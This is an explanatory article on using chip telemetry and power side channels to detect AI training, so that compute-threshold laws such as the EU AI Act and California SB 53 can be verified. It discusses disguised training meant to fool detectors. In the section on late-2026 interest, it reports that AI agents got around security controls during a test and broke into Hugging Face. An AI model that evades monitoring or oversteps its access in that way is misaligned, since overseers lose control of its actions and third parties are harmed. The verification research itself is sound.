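# Detecting AI training on chips to verify compute rules, and the problem of evasion strategies nobody has listed

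## Compute thresholds and why governments might want to detect training

Training detection is the attempt to tell, from measurements of computer chips, whether they are training an artificial intelligence (AI) model or doing some other job. Researchers study it as a possible way to check compliance with AI rules. Several laws apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computation, and governments mostly have to rely on developers to report when they have crossed that threshold. A program that could recognise training would give governments a second source of information. However, some developers may want to disguise their training, and they may find ways to do so that the program's designers never thought of.

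### Training, inference and the arithmetic of compute

Each model that these laws cover is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine how it responds to an input. *Training* is computation that changes the weights. The developer feeds in text, measures how badly the model predicts each next word, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over trillions of words. *Inference* is running the model without changing its weights, as when a chatbot answers a question.

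Both run mostly on AI chips, processors that do enormous numbers of multiplications in parallel. Companies install thousands of them in data centres and connect them with fast links. A job running on one or more chips is a *workload*, and the same chips can switch from training a model to serving a chatbot's customers within a day. A *detector* is a program that infers the kind of workload, either from telemetry (the readings a chip reports about itself, such as power draw, temperature and memory use) or from measurements outside the chip. The *operator* owns or runs the chips, and the *verifier* is the government, auditor or treaty partner that wants to check them.

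*Compute* is the amount of calculation a task uses. The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for fractions and very large values. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second.

For a standard language model, two figures give a decent estimate of the total. One is N, the number of parameters. The other is D, the number of tokens, which are the words and word fragments that the model processes. Each token takes the model through roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, so a single forward pass costs about 2N operations. Inference stops there. Training then works backwards through the network, calculating how the error depends on each layer's inputs and also how it depends on each weight. Each of those calculations costs about as much as the forward pass, which adds another 4N.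 Hence:

- training compute ≈ 6ND
- inference compute ≈ 2ND

DeepMind's Chinchilla, a language model from 2022, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so its training took about 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.4 × 10^12), or 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP. At the same ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, 10^26 FLOP would be enough to train a model with about 900 billion parameters on 18 trillion tokens. The formula leaves out some computation, such as the extra work of relating distant parts of a long document. For models that send each token through only part of the network, N should count only the parameters in use. The formula is still accurate enough for order-of-magnitude comparisons with the thresholds, which are powers of ten.

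Inference takes a third as much compute per token as training. Once customers have run three times as many tokens through a model as its developer used to train it, inference has used as much compute as training did, and a popular chatbot can go well past that point. So even if a verifier could count every operation in a data centre, the total would not show whether anybody had trained a model there. The verifier also needs to know what kind of work the operations were for.

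It helps to turn the thresholds into hardware. Assume a chip that delivers 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, which is around 40% of the advertised peak of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip. (The rest goes mostly to waiting for data and for other chips.) A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so one chip gets through about 3.5 × 10^21 operations in that time, and

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 8.64 × 10^6) ≈ 29,000 chips.

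Reaching 10^25 FLOP in 100 days would take about 2,900 chips. Using more chips shortens the time needed, so 10,000 chips would reach 10^26 FLOP in 290 days and 100,000 would reach it in 29. Faster chips would lower all of these figures. With the assumed chip, anyone who wants to reach 10^26 FLOP in a few months needs tens of thousands of specialised processors, plus the buildings and electricity to run them.

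### Why rules use compute, and the trouble with it

A legislator worried about dangerous AI would presumably rather regulate dangerous models directly, but nobody can test a model before it exists, and testing one afterwards takes skill and leaves room for argument. A developer can put a number on a training run's compute before the run starts, because it has to find and pay for the chips. Few organisations have very large amounts of compute. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) points out that training at the largest scale has a big physical and logistical footprint, so the organisations that do it tend to be large enough to cope with regulation.

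The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the state's law on the most advanced AI models, lists similar criteria. Every year, starting by January 1, 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions. It must consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Compute does well on the first two criteria, but it does well on the third only if outsiders can measure it.

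The main objection to compute thresholds is that compute is a rough proxy for what a model can do. Researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from fewer operations, so a fixed threshold covers different capabilities each year. Some harmful models are also small; Shavit's example is computer vision for terrorist drones. Even for large models, the relationship between compute and capability is imprecise. Shavit described training compute as an indicator of capability, but conceded that extrapolations from it could not yet reliably predict which abilities a model would have, and left the choice of threshold as an open problem.

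Defenders of thresholds mostly accept this and reply that compute only has to work as a first filter. It picks out the few models that need tests, risk assessments and reports, and those deal with capability. Regulators can change the threshold as technology changes, and can add other criteria for models that fall below it. Shavit also raised the possibility that new and unfamiliar abilities tend to appear first in the models trained with the most compute, which would support using compute as the filter.

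That seems a fair answer for a rule that triggers paperwork. If the threshold is badly placed, some developers file unnecessary reports, or a model worth examining goes unexamined for a while. The answer is much weaker for a rule that forbids training above a certain size, because the whole policy then depends on the threshold. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates the question of whether a developer stayed under a threshold from the question of whether the threshold is adequate. A verifier might establish beyond doubt that a model took fewer than X operations to train, but showing that staying under X addresses the danger would still take a separate analysis.

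The proxy problem also affects detection, because a government that wanted to keep covering the same capabilities would have to lower its threshold as methods improved. Each tenfold reduction cuts the hardware needed to reach the threshold in the same time by nine-tenths. At 10^24 FLOP, the example above takes 290 chips for 100 days instead of 29,000, and the smaller run is harder to find among all the other work in the world's data centres.

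### The thresholds as of December 2026

| Rule | Threshold | What crossing it triggers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | Reports to the federal government on training, security and safety tests | Rescinded January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Presumption of "systemic risk", with duties to assess and reduce it | In application; enforceable since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Public report on each model released; more for large companies | In force since January 2026 |
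| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Much as in California, plus a filed disclosure statement for large companies | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | Much as in New York, plus a yearly outside audit for large companies | Takes effect January 1, 2027; audits from 2028 |

The threshold of 10^26 operations entered American policy through Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed in October 2023. The order also set a threshold a thousand times lower, at 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, which implies that one threshold does not suit every risk. President Donald Trump rescinded the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, but the 10^26 threshold remains in state law.

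California's version applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. Developers of these models must publish a short transparency report when they release one. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. They must also send the state a summary of any risk assessment they make of models in internal use.

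The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies California's definition of a covered model almost word for word, including the rule about later modifications. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 and a renegotiated version on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois followed in July with the first of the three laws to make large developers hire independent auditors, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) explains.

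The European Union set its threshold ten times lower. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and therefore poses systemic risk, once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page (text current at 27 July 2026). The Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate models below the threshold and amend the threshold to reflect better algorithms or hardware. The Act is taking effect in stages and will apply in full in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline that its research service updated in October 2026. But the duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

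People disagree about whether 10^25 is still the right threshold. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass it within months, and that the Commission had not committed to changing it, although experts and EU governments had urged an update. They presumably want it raised, so that the rules cover only the most advanced models. But improving algorithms are a reason to lower it, since they let smaller training runs reach today's capabilities.

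### Who does the counting

None of these laws requires compute to be measured on the chips themselves. In the EU, the company that provides the model estimates its own training compute, and must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. Under Commission guidelines from 2025, the company can base its estimate on its hardware (number of chips, hours, speed and utilisation) or on the model, using the 6ND formula. The Commission can demand documents and evaluate a model, but only if it knows the model exists.

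Whether California's law applies depends on compute, but developers don't have to publish the compute figure. They must publish other details, such as the release date, languages and intended uses. The statute contains no power to inspect data centres. Developers don't have to publish a transparency report for a model that never leaves the company, although large developers must still submit their summaries on internal use. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation by a large developer, but only if someone notices the violation.

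New York and Illinois also require large developers to file a disclosure statement. New York's law requires company names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the new state office that receives the statements can ask for more. Illinois's auditors will check whether a company is following its own safety framework. This provides outside scrutiny of companies that hire auditors, but not of a company that never admits to being above the threshold.

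*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a study of SB 53 for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the approach as trusting companies to manage risks and disclose their evidence, while government bodies verify their claims. For determining who is over the threshold, the laws have a well-developed system for trusting companies but not for verifying what they claim. Whistleblower protections are probably the closest the laws come to verification, since an employee who knows the true figure can report it.

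This may matter less for now than it sounds. The best-known developers advertise their models and have clearly passed 10^26, so a regulator can tell that they are covered without technical detection. Self-reporting is weakest where nothing prompts disclosure, such as when a company stays just under the threshold, a customer rents chips under a vague description, or a model is meant for internal or government use. It is weaker still if the rule is a prohibition, because a developer who reports honestly would be admitting a violation.

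### Three parties that might use a detector

A cloud provider might want to check its tenants, the customers who rent its chips. The provider owns the hardware, so it has good reason to trust the telemetry, but a tenant might misdescribe the job. Executive Order 14110 told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models with potential uses in cyberattacks. If a detector raises an alarm, the provider can ask the customer about it, so a false alarm leads to little more than an awkward conversation. However, the provider sees only its own chips, so if a tenant rents from several companies, each sees only part of the tenant's total compute.

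When a regulator checks a company, the company owns the chips and supplies the readings, but the regulator has legal powers. Shavit compares this to financial regulation, where firms must keep transaction records and face civil or criminal penalties for breaking the rules. After an alarm, the regulator can demand documents, and a refusal is itself grounds for suspicion.

A state may also want to check another state's compliance, under a treaty or some looser agreement. The operator may then be the government itself, or a company under its protection, and it can call on intelligence agencies to help it cheat. No court can compel it to open its records. Shavit nonetheless thinks such agreements are possible where both sides gain from them, and cites the START treaties, under which Russia let American inspectors carry out random checks on its missiles in return for assurance about American ones.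 Baker and colleagues, writing mainly about this case, say the verifier has to confirm both that the workloads an operator has declared are what the operator says they are, and that there are no undeclared workloads, either in known data centres or in hidden ones. A detector could help with undeclared training in a known data centre. It can't help with a data centre that nobody has found, which is one reason Baker and colleagues propose six separate layers of verification.

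A detector good enough for a cloud provider could therefore be useless to a treaty inspector, even though its laboratory score is the same for both. The inspector faces a more capable opponent, has less reason to trust the readings, and could wreck the agreement with a false accusation.

### Shavit's proposal

Shavit's 2023 paper set out early on how compute monitoring might work in practice, and later proposals reuse many of its parts. It takes nuclear inspection as its model. The same centrifuges can enrich uranium for a reactor or a bomb, and since 1970 the Non-Proliferation Treaty has let countries have reactors while the International Atomic Energy Agency checks for weapons work. AI chips pose a similar problem because the same hardware can train a useful model or a dangerous one. Shavit assumes an opponent that would gain from breaking the rules but will do so only if it can still appear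 compliant.

Under the scheme, software built into each chip occasionally saves a copy of whatever portion of a model's weights is in the chip's memory, as a fingerprint of the training. The operator keeps a transcript of every training run, which includes the data, the settings and copies of the weights at intervals. Inspectors then pick chips at random, and the operator must produce the matching transcript for each fingerprint saved on them. The two sides check together that rerunning the training would have produced those weights, using methods that keep the model and data confidential. Once a transcript passes this check, the inspectors can use it to learn how much compute the run took or what kind of data went in. The countries that make chips also track each one through the supply chain, so that nobody can secretly stockpile chips and understate the total to inspectors.

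Random sampling makes it practical to check a large fleet of chips. Suppose an operator has 290,000 chips and used 2,900 of them, or 1%, for a forbidden training run at the 10^25 level. If each of those 2,900 chips saved at least one fingerprint of the run, a random sample of 300 chips from the fleet would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99^300) of including at least one of them. The sample can stay at 300 even if the fleet is much larger, as long as the same share of chips was used for the run.

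Shavit acknowledged that the paper's design is high-level and depends on solving several open technical problems. Hundreds of thousands of chips had already shipped without the necessary security features, and governments might be unable to upgrade or even locate them, so the system could catch only training runs above a certain size. The scheme would be much less useful if small-scale training came to produce the most dangerous models. It also wouldn't stop people from copying the weights of a forbidden model once someone had trained it and running them on ordinary hardware.

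The design also requires the operator to run the logging software, store the transcripts and cooperate in the reruns. A detector that reads power draw or memory use requires far less of the operator, but it provides weaker evidence. It supports only an inference about the kind of work a chip was doing, whereas Shavit's inspectors would have the weights and a record of how they were trained.

### New interest in late 2026

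Proposals to hold back AI development and check that developers comply date back to at least March 2023, when an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, called for a public and verifiable pause on training models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. The idea gained force in the second half of 2026. In July, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents got around security controls during a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that the incident fell outside SB 53, and that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, considered this a mistake. In September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, a leading developer, called for the industry to slow down. He wanted outside evaluators and an antitrust waiver so that companies could coordinate on safety. *Anthropic's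 Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* (Constantin, 2026) observed that Europe had put much of this into law a year earlier.

Slowing down is harder to verify than publishing a safety framework, since every participant has to believe that the others are slowing down too. On December 7, California legislators introduced a group of bills that raise this problem. The most relevant is Senator Josh Becker's SB 27. According to Mowshowitz's *RTFB* (2026), it would limit the share of compute that developers can devote to AI research and development, delay the use of new models in that research, and potentially let the government cap the speed of progress or model capabilities. Mowshowitz endorses the bill but expects some very good objections to its main provisions. SB 27 may never take effect. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that a draft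 federal law, which its sponsors have yet to introduce formally, would override state laws on AI model development for three years.

A limit on the share of compute going to research depends on what all of a company's chips are doing, month by month, whereas a threshold applies to the total compute behind one model, which a developer can add up from its own records after the run. The company also has a strong incentive to describe research as something else. A training detector would help with only part of this problem, because AI research also uses a great deal of inference, and some training, such as adapting a finished model to a customer's documents, has little to do with research.

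## What counts as training

People who write about compute rules use *training* in three senses. To an engineer, training is computation that changes a model's weights. To a lawyer, it is computation that counts towards a threshold. To someone watching a sensor, it is activity that resembles known examples of training. All three would call a large, conventional run training, but they disagree about much of the ordinary work at an AI company. Even if a detector works as intended and nobody is hiding anything, its result can therefore be right in one sense and wrong in another.

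### A single training step

The smallest possible model has one weight, w, and predicts an output by multiplying its input by w. Suppose w is 3, the input is 2 and the correct output is 10. One step of training goes like this:

1. In the forward pass, the model makes its prediction, 3 × 2 = 6. The training program then measures the error, here by squaring the difference: (6 − 10)² = 16.
2. In the backward pass, the program works out how the error would change if w changed slightly. The slope is 2 × (6 − 10) × 2 = −16, so raising w would reduce the error.
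3. In the weight update, the program moves w a little in that direction. With a step size of 0.05, the new weight is 3 + 0.05 × 16 = 3.8. The prediction becomes 7.6 and the error falls to 5.76.

A large language model goes through the same stages with billions of weights, arranged in layers, and often millions of tokens per step. As the 6ND formula assumes, the backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, because the program calculates slopes for each layer's inputs as well as for its weights. Those inputs come from the layer before, so the program needs their slopes to calculate that layer's slopes. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) treat this two-to-one ratio as a physical constraint on anyone who trains a model, since the extra operations use energy.

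Engineers define training by the weight update, which accounts for roughly a millionth of the arithmetic. In a step with 4 million tokens, the forward and backward passes take about 24 million operations per weight, and the update takes perhaps 20. A sensor therefore responds mostly to what surrounds the update, such as the backward passes, the intermediate results held in memory for them, and the traffic between chips as they combine their gradients.

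Inference has no backward pass and no weight update, so the chips can discard most of a layer's intermediate results once the next layer has used them. A chatbot also has to write its answer one token at a time, whereas in training the whole text is already available and all its tokens can be processed together. But the forward pass is the same calculation in both cases, and the backward pass consists largely of the same kind of multiplication, so no single operation shows that a chip is being used for training.

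The physical sense of "training" therefore depends on labelled examples. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded 23.4 hours of the current flowing into a graphics processing unit (GPU), the most common type of AI chip, while it was idle, training or running inference. Rahman and Tajdari's examples of training range from a small image classifier to language models with 70 billion parameters. Their readings, which include power and temperature, show the physical effects of a computation without giving access to its code, weights or data.

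### What the laws count

The most detailed counting rules are in an annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, but they aren't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the AI Act.

The annex contains two definitions of training compute. The first helps to decide whether a model is general-purpose, for which the Commission's rough test is more than 10^23 FLOP of training compute and the ability to generate language, or to turn text into images or video. Under this definition, the developer counts only compute that contributes directly to updating the weights, which is close to the engineer's definition. The second applies to the 10^25 FLOP threshold for systemic risk. Under it, the developer counts cumulative compute, which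 as a general rule means all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities.

Even the broader definition has exceptions. Some training programs save memory by discarding intermediate results and repeating the forward pass to recompute them when needed. Repeating the whole pass raises the work per token from 6N operations to 8N, where N is the number of parameters, but the developer can leave the extra 2N out of the legal total. Even for a run that everyone would call training, a perfect count of the operations on the chips could then exceed that total by a third.

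The US state laws have no such annex, only their rule that the compute total includes the original training run and the developer's later modifications. *California SB 53* (2025), as copied in AGORA's archive of AI laws, does not mention synthetic data or experiments in its definition of a covered model. The Illinois General Assembly's engrossed bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, has the same counting rule as the California and New York laws.

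The table below applies the three senses to ordinary work, assuming that nobody is disguising anything.

| Work | Do weights change? | EU total for the 10^25 threshold | US state laws | Likely appearance to a sensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A developer fine-tunes its own model | Yes | Counts | Counts | Training |
| A model writes attempts during reinforcement learning | No | Probably counts | Probably counts | Inference |
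| A developer trains a separate model to grade those attempts | Yes | Need not count | Not mentioned | Training |
| A model writes private data for later training | No | Counts | Not mentioned | Inference |
| Researchers train small models to test an idea | Yes | Need not count | Not mentioned | Training |
| Testers evaluate a finished model | No | Need not count | Not mentioned | Inference |

### Fine-tuning

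Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on a smaller and more specialised dataset. In one common method, the developer freezes the original weights and trains a small number of added ones. Engineers call this training even though the original model doesn't change, and Rahman and Tajdari also label it as training.

What legally counts as training depends on who does the work. The Commission treats a model's lifecycle as starting with its large pre-training run, which builds its general abilities. It counts any later work by the same company, before or after release, as part of the same model. So if a company uses 9 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training and another 2 × 10^24 for fine-tuning later, its total of 1.1 × 10^25 crosses the threshold.

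The legal result would be different if another company did the same fine-tuning, even if the job ran on the same chips and produced the same readings. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. A third of 9 × 10^24 is 3 × 10^24, so this company would stay below the limit.

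The share of the original compute used to modify a model is also a doubtful guide to how much the model has changed. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a post on the law blog Technology's Legal Edge, described institutions whose fine-tuning quickly and materially changed a model's capabilities using far less than a third of the original compute.

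California has no one-third rule. It defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, more computing power than the threshold to train the model. That seems to exclude a company that adds a little training to another company's model, but the wording is less clear about one that adds a lot.

A detector could reasonably flag all of these jobs as training. But to apply either set of rules, a verifier would also need to know which model the job started from, who trained that model and how much compute its training took. Chip readings taken during fine-tuning don't contain this information.

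### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning teaches a model by trial and error. The model writes several attempts at a task, such as a maths problem or a piece of software, and a grader scores them. The training program then adjusts the weights to make the high-scoring attempts more likely. Writing the attempts, called *rollouts*, is inference, since the model only runs forwards.

Generating rollouts can take up most of the computation in a reinforcement learning run. For a model with N parameters, generating a token takes about 2N operations and training on it takes about 6N. If the developer trains on every token, generation accounts for a quarter of the arithmetic. If the developer trains on one token in ten, it accounts for 77%. Generation's share of chip time is usually larger than its share of the arithmetic, because chips tend to generate text less efficiently than they train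 on it. Most of a reinforcement learning run may therefore not count as training under the engineer's definition.

The state laws include computing for reinforcement learning in the total. This is most naturally read as covering the whole process, including rollouts, but the statutes aren't explicit. The EU annex doesn't name reinforcement learning, but rollouts probably count, both because they contribute to the model's capabilities and because they are a kind of privately generated training data, which the Commission expects developers to include.

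Some developers train a separate *reward model* to score the main model's outputs. Training it changes its weights and would register as training on a sensor, but the EU lets developers leave that compute out of the main model's total. That total can therefore include some inference and exclude some training.

Rollouts are hard to distinguish from serving customers by looking at the hardware, since a model is generating text in both cases. Rollouts are part of training because the developer later uses them to adjust the weights, possibly on other chips.

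### Synthetic data

A developer can also have a model write training material, called *synthetic data*, well in advance, for itself or for another model. The legal and technical senses of "training" differ especially widely in this case.

Suppose a model with 500 billion parameters generates 10 trillion tokens. The developer then trains a new model with 50 billion parameters on the best 2 trillion.

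- writing the data: 2 × (5 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 10^25 FLOP
- training the new model: 6 × (5 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^12) = 6 × 10^23 FLOP

If the data stays private, the Commission wants the developer to count the compute used to generate all of it, including the 8 trillion tokens it discarded, because it had to generate those to find the good ones. The new model's cumulative training compute is then 1.06 × 10^25 FLOP, just over the threshold for systemic risk, and about 94% of that is inference. Under the annex's narrower definition, the same model's training compute is 6 × 10^23 FLOP.

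Compute spent on publicly accessible synthetic data need not count, since developers may be unable to tell such data from other public text. Compute spent on a failed experiment in generating data does not count either, if the developer discards the results, though rejected samples from a successful project do. Whether a job counts can therefore depend on a decision the developer makes months after the chips have finished, so no reading taken during the job could reveal its status.

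The new model in the example learns from a larger one, which is called *distillation*. EU developers need not count the compute used to train the larger model. New York's law originally covered any model distilled from a frontier model, but the amended version dropped this, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). None of the three state laws now mentions synthetic data in its counting rule, so a developer could argue either that generating the data was part of "the original training run" or that it was separate work beforehand.

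### Experiments and specialised models

Before a large run, researchers train many small models to compare methods. These runs are training in both the technical and the physical sense. The EU leaves such exploratory work out of the final model's compute total, on the grounds that it improves that model only through what people learned from it. But if a developer merges an experimental model into the final one, or uses its weights as a starting point, the compute used to produce those weights counts.

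The state laws refer only to the original run and later modifications, so they seem to exclude experiments too. The New York State Senate also exempted academic research on AI models at the state's accredited colleges and universities.

Experiments would regularly give a verifier correct but irrelevant detections, as would large models built for a single purpose. One of the Commission's examples is a weather model trained with 10^24 FLOP. That is ten times the compute in the Commission's rough test for a general-purpose model, but the weather model doesn't qualify because it can't do a wide range of tasks. The other examples include models that play chess or sharpen images. The state laws likewise apply only to models trained on broad data and adaptable to many different tasks.

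To tell a weather model from a chatbot, a verifier needs to know something about the data or the finished model. Rahman and Tajdari chose readings that reveal neither, to protect the operator's privacy. That should make monitoring easier for companies to accept, but the verifier must find out by other means whether the law covers the model.

### Sorting compute by purpose

A limit on how much compute companies devote to AI research would need categories that include both training and inference. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose classifying compute by whether it advances AI capabilities. Companies would disclose how they divide their compute, perhaps every two weeks, and outside auditors would check the figures.

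Their "capabilities" category covers any work with a positive effect on capabilities, even if it also improves safety. It includes training more capable models, experiments to improve algorithms and data, generating or filtering data, and internal inference that supports any of these. Other compute goes to serving customers, running classifiers that look for misuse, and research with minimal effects on capabilities. Some is idle. In their illustrative disclosure for a company, the shares are:

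| Use of compute | Share |
|---|---|
| Capabilities research and development | 64% |
| Serving customers, with no use in training | 19% |
| Serving customers, where the results feed back into capabilities | 2% |
| Safeguard classifiers | 4% |
| Other research and development | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

Dean and Larsen list rollouts under internal inference, along with evaluations and the coding agents that a company's own staff use. Inference that serves capabilities work counts toward the capabilities total, so there is no need to decide whether rollouts are really training. This accounting also covers a coding agent that spends a week improving the software for the next model, which a rule about weight updates would leave out.

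The drawback is that somebody has to establish what each job was for. Two coding agents can run the same model on the same type of chip, one for a paying customer and the other for the company's own researchers. Two fine-tuning runs can look identical even if one produces a better misuse classifier and the other a more capable model. Dean and Larsen therefore want companies to log every workload. For research jobs, the log would record the owner, the code, the datasets and links to any other jobs or AI agents that the job started. For inference, it would record the user, the model, the number of tokens and whether the output feeds into training. AI systems and people would then use these records to sort the jobs.

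Dean and Larsen concede that they can't define the capabilities category precisely and that it has many edge cases. They think the exact definition matters little as long as companies can't use compute outside the category in ways that greatly advance capabilities. That aim is sensible, but checking it requires someone who understands the research. The disclosures they propose would describe a random sample of the projects that a company puts outside the category, perhaps 30 at a time. Misclassification is still among the problems that worry them most, and they note that it can happen without explicit deception.

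The Institute for Progress, a think tank, has a narrower proposal. It would specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks, set a threshold for each, and encourage companies to move resources elsewhere once they exceed one. A shorter list of activities might lead to fewer disputes about classification, but a verifier would still have to know what research a company was doing.

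Physical signals could expose some errors in the log. A chip listed as idle shouldn't draw as much power as a busy one, and a job listed as inference shouldn't behave like training. But if the log correctly lists a job as inference and names the wrong customer, the power readings won't reveal the error.

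## How a detector recognises training

Researchers proposed identifying programs by the power they draw before anyone suggested using the method to enforce AI rules. In *Catch Me If You Can*, Copos and Peisert (2020) wanted to help supercomputer centres catch users who ran other programs, such as cryptocurrency miners, instead of the science they had signed up to do. They attached one power sensor to a rack of 36 machines at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California and ran 12 scientific test programs. At best, 97% of their identifications were correct.

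*The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) used seven readings built into the GPUs. Its 3,430 labelled jobs covered 26 types of neural network, and the best classifier identified the right type 93% of the time from a minute of readings. The same method was about ten percentage points less accurate on the first minute of a job, possibly because jobs tend to start by loading data in similar ways.

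Neither study is enough for a verifier, because Copos and Peisert left aside users who deliberately hide their work, and Tang and colleagues recorded only training, with no inference to compare it with. Two studies from 2026 compare training with inference. Rahman and Tajdari, published in June, use readings that a GPU reports about itself. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, use a sensor clipped to the GPU's power cables.

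### From readings to a probability

Despite the different sensors, the two detectors go through the same four steps:

1. They take readings. Rahman and Tajdari collect nine numbers once a second: how busy the processor and its memory are, how much memory is in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data going to and from the rest of the computer. Gargiulo and Kulp measure only the current flowing into the GPU, but they do it about ten million times a second.
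2. They cut the readings into windows of time. Rahman and Tajdari's main results use 30-second windows that start every 15 seconds, so neighbouring windows overlap. Gargiulo and Kulp use separate recordings of five seconds.
3. They summarise each window in a fixed set of numbers, called features. There are 166 in the first study and 30 in the second.
4. They pass the features to a classifier, which has learned from labelled examples and estimates the chance that the window shows training.

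Most of the first study's features are ordinary statistics, such as the average, spread and maximum of each reading. Others describe how a reading changes over time. If a GPU repeatedly draws 600 watts for four seconds and then 300 watts for one, a copy of its power readings shifted by five seconds matches the original exactly, so the correlation between them is 1. With a shift of one or two seconds, the dips no longer coincide and the correlation is −0.25. A load that fluctuated at random would give values near zero for every shift. Rahman and Tajdari calculate this correlation for power, processor use and memory use, with shifts of 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 seconds. A regular cycle shows up in these correlations even if the average power is normal.

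Gargiulo and Kulp's features mostly describe frequency, meaning how much of the variation in the current is slow and how much is fast. Almost all of the variation was below 20,000 cycles a second. The weight update stood out more than any other part of training, and inference has no such phase. The update involves little arithmetic, but the chip still has to fetch and rewrite the weights. Memory speed probably limits the chip during that time, so its arithmetic units do less and the current drops.

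Both studies classify windows with a *random forest*, which is a collection of decision trees. Each tree sorts windows by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the average power is above a certain value. It learns these questions from a random selection of the labelled examples. The forest combines the trees' answers, so if 360 of 400 trees classify a window as training, it puts the chance of training at about 90%.

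Each detector contains two forests. The first separates AI work from everything else, and the second separates training from inference. Rahman and Tajdari let the first forest use every feature, because the amount of memory and power in use is a good clue to whether a job is AI. They withhold the absolute memory and power levels from the second forest so that it doesn't memorise how much power a particular model uses on a particular GPU.

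The user still has to decide how high the estimated chance must be before the detector flags a window. A regulator looking for secret training might accept more false alarms to miss less of it, while a cloud provider would probably choose a higher threshold to avoid bothering customers. Changing the threshold doesn't require retraining the forest.

A single physical measurement would be simpler than 166 features. One candidate is arithmetic intensity, the number of calculations a chip does for each byte it moves to or from memory, which tends to be high in training. Rahman and Tajdari measured it in 286 configurations of non-training work, which they had picked as difficult cases, and 101 fell within the range for training. A rule based on arithmetic intensity alone would have wrongly flagged about a third of these configurations, so the detector also needs data on how the readings change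 over time.

### Accuracy on familiar hardware

Rahman and Tajdari made 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia GPU, from a laptop chip to the B200, a recent data-centre processor. Of these, 867 were training, 352 were inference, and 185 were other work such as physics simulations, video processing and cryptocurrency mining. To test the classifier, they split the runs into five groups, trained it on four and tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until they had tested it on every group. They kept all the windows from one run in the same group so that the classifier couldn't score well by recognising a run it had been partly trained on.

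On this pooled data, the detector classified 98.2% of windows correctly, with a detection rate of 98.9% and a false alarm rate of 3.06%. That false alarm rate would be a nuisance across thousands of chips that each produce a new window every 15 seconds.

The 98.2% accuracy covers disguised training as well as ordinary work. Rahman and Tajdari disguised 421 of the 867 training runs. The classifier could learn from some of these before being tested on others of the same kind, so the figure doesn't measure how well it detects unfamiliar disguises. Its performance on those was much less consistent.

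A classifier trained on data from all nine GPU models was 100% accurate on new runs of undisguised work, but most of these runs were of programs already in its training data. When Rahman and Tajdari left a whole program out of the training data and tested the classifier on it, accuracy averaged 97.6%. That figure is probably the better guide to ordinary use, since a real data centre would run many programs that the detector's designers had never recorded. The dataset also had large gaps, with no routine data processing and no inference for many users at once, which is how a commercial chatbot works.

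Gargiulo and Kulp used only one GPU, an Nvidia H200, but a wider range of language models. They recorded 17 openly available models with 4 billion to 21 billion parameters. Each model ran inference and three forms of training, ten times each, for a total of 680 recordings. Another 250 came from 25 non-AI workloads, including sorting, Fourier transforms and an idle GPU. Together, the 930 undisguised recordings last a little over an hour and a quarter.

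The detector correctly sorted 97% of recordings into training, inference and non-AI work when tested on language models that were absent from its training data. Labelling every recording "training" would have been right 55% of the time, because training made up more than half of the collection.

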